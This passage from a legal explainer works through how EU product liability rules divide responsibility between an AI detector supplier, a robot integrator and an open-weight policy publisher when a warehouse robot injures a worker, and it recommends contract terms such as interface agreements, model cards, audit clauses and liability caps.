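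C could still end up paying all the compensation. The Product Liability Directive allows an integrator to waive, by contract, its right to recover compensation from a small software supplier. "Small" means fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. Many AI start-ups qualify. C might agree to this in return for a lower price, but A would then have less financial reason to look for weaknesses.

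Now suppose that A had released a corrected model two months before the accident and C was still testing it. The release alone does not prove that the old model was defective. But C remains responsible if its robots lack updates they need to stay safe, as long as supplying those updates is within its control. Careful testing is a good reason for delay, but it does not defend C against a claim that does not depend on fault. C should restrict the arm's movements until the tests are finished.

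### A condition that the integrator ignored

A's instructions require a camera height between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. C mounts the camera at 2.2 metres so that it can see over pallets, and the detector misses the worker.

C is liable for the robot. A can argue that its detector works properly when C installs it correctly. Even if the detector is defective, A escapes liability if it proves that the robot's defect is due to C's design. The written height limit gives A good evidence for both arguments.

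A could still be liable, because the court also considers foreseeable misuse. People can ignore a limit stated in a manual, as happened in the 2016 Tesla crash. Suppose A knows that integrators often mount the camera too high, and the module could easily check its own height. A court may then expect A to design the module so that it won't start when mounted too high, which would also protect the worker better than a lawsuit.

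### A condition too vague to check

This time, A's instructions specify only "adequate lighting". C measures 150 lux in the darkest aisle and considers that adequate, but the detector needs 200 lux.

C is again liable to the worker. But A can no longer easily blame C's design, because C did not clearly contradict the instructions. The court considers installation instructions when deciding whether a product is defective, so the vague wording may support a finding that the detector is defective.

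National law determines how the firms finally split the damages, and the split would depend heavily on their records. If A's file contains poor results at 150 lux that A never passed on, C can argue that A should pay most of the damages. If C never tested the detector in that aisle or asked what "adequate" meant, A can argue that C should pay most of them. A could have written "at least 200 lux" in the instructions at no expense, and C could then have checked the light level with a light meter.

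### What to put in the contract

Car manufacturers and their suppliers divide safety work in a development interface agreement, which the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires when several firms develop a safety-related system. The agreement names the people responsible for safety at each firm, assigns the tasks, and lists the documents that each firm must give the other. An agreement between A and C might contain these entries:

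| Subject | Firm A | Firm C |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | States the permitted height and tilt | Measures both on the finished robot |
| Kneeling people | Reports trials and misses by direction | Repeats the tests with its own camera |
| Delay | States the longest delay on a named computer | Measures the time until the arm stops |
| Accident | Reruns the recorded images on the same model version | Secures the images, logs and settings |

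This kind of agreement works best when the supplier develops a part for a particular customer. When C buys a finished detector, A has already done most of its work, so the agreement mainly records what A did and which results it will share. C may also be too small to negotiate. A could save both firms time by offering all its customers the same agreement.

Many AI developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, training data, test results and known limits. The integrator should attach the card to the contract and have the supplier guarantee that it is accurate. If a figure is wrong, the integrator can claim for breach of contract, including for losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

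Audit rights would allow C to inspect A's test records itself, but they would burden a supplier with many customers. If 200 integrators each spent two days a year at A's office, A would have to host 400 days of audits. A more reasonable clause would allow an audit only after a serious accident, or when the detector performs much worse at a site than expected from A's figures.

An independent laboratory can also review A's file under a confidentiality agreement and answer a fixed set of questions for all customers. For example, C would want to know whether the same people appeared in the training and test images, and how many knelt with their backs to the camera. If A pays the laboratory, A's customers should help choose the questions. For a certified detector, the notified body's evaluation report may already answer some of these questions, and C can refuse to buy unless A consents to the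 report's release.

The contract should also specify how long A keeps its records. An injured person generally has ten years from the sale of the robot to sue, but A only has to keep its file for ten years from the earlier sale of the detector. A could lawfully delete the file while C still faces claims. A third party could store the model, test images and records, and release them to C if A goes bankrupt.

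Finally, C should look for a cap on A's liability. If A's standard terms cap it at the licence fee of, say, €5,000, C might recover only that much of the €300,000 it paid to the worker. The contract can instead set a higher cap and require A to carry insurance that covers it.

### Open-weight policies without a responsible supplier

None of these contract terms help if C downloads a policy whose weights (the learned parameters) a university group has published for anyone to use. The group has not agreed to answer questions, report failures or keep old versions.

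The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If C builds such a policy into a robot it sells, C is liable for the policy's defects and cannot use these rules to recover anything from the university group. A company that publishes a policy as part of its business can be liable as the maker of a component, even if the download is free. Licences often include an "as is" clause, which can prevent C from making a contractual claim but does not limit the company's liability to an injured worker.

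It can be hard to tell when publishing software is a commercial activity. The Product Liability Directive gives two clear cases: software supplied for a price, and software supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Taylor Wessing's *OSS and liability in light of the new product liability directive*, which comments on the draft, describes uncertainty about where commercial activity begins. A university project with industrial sponsors, for example, would be hard to classify.

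Open-weight models are also not always open-source. Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can freely use, change and pass on. A policy whose licence forbids industrial use does not fit this description, and C may not be allowed to put it in a warehouse robot. Even where Article 25(4) of the AI Act applies, it exempts third parties that publish components other than general-purpose AI models under a free and open-source licence.

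C therefore has to do the supplier's work itself. It must store the exact files and the licence, because the publisher may replace or delete them. It must work out, test and document the policy's assumptions. It must also watch for problems that other users report, since nobody will warn it.

The advantage of an open policy over B's is that C can examine the weights, change them and give them to any laboratory without asking permission. If the developers have also published their training recordings, C may know more about the open policy than about B's. This makes an open policy a reasonable choice for picking, provided that C limits the arm's speed and force independently of the policy. For a safety function, C would be better off with a firm that packages the policy, tests it and takes responsibility for it, because that firm would then be the module supplier.
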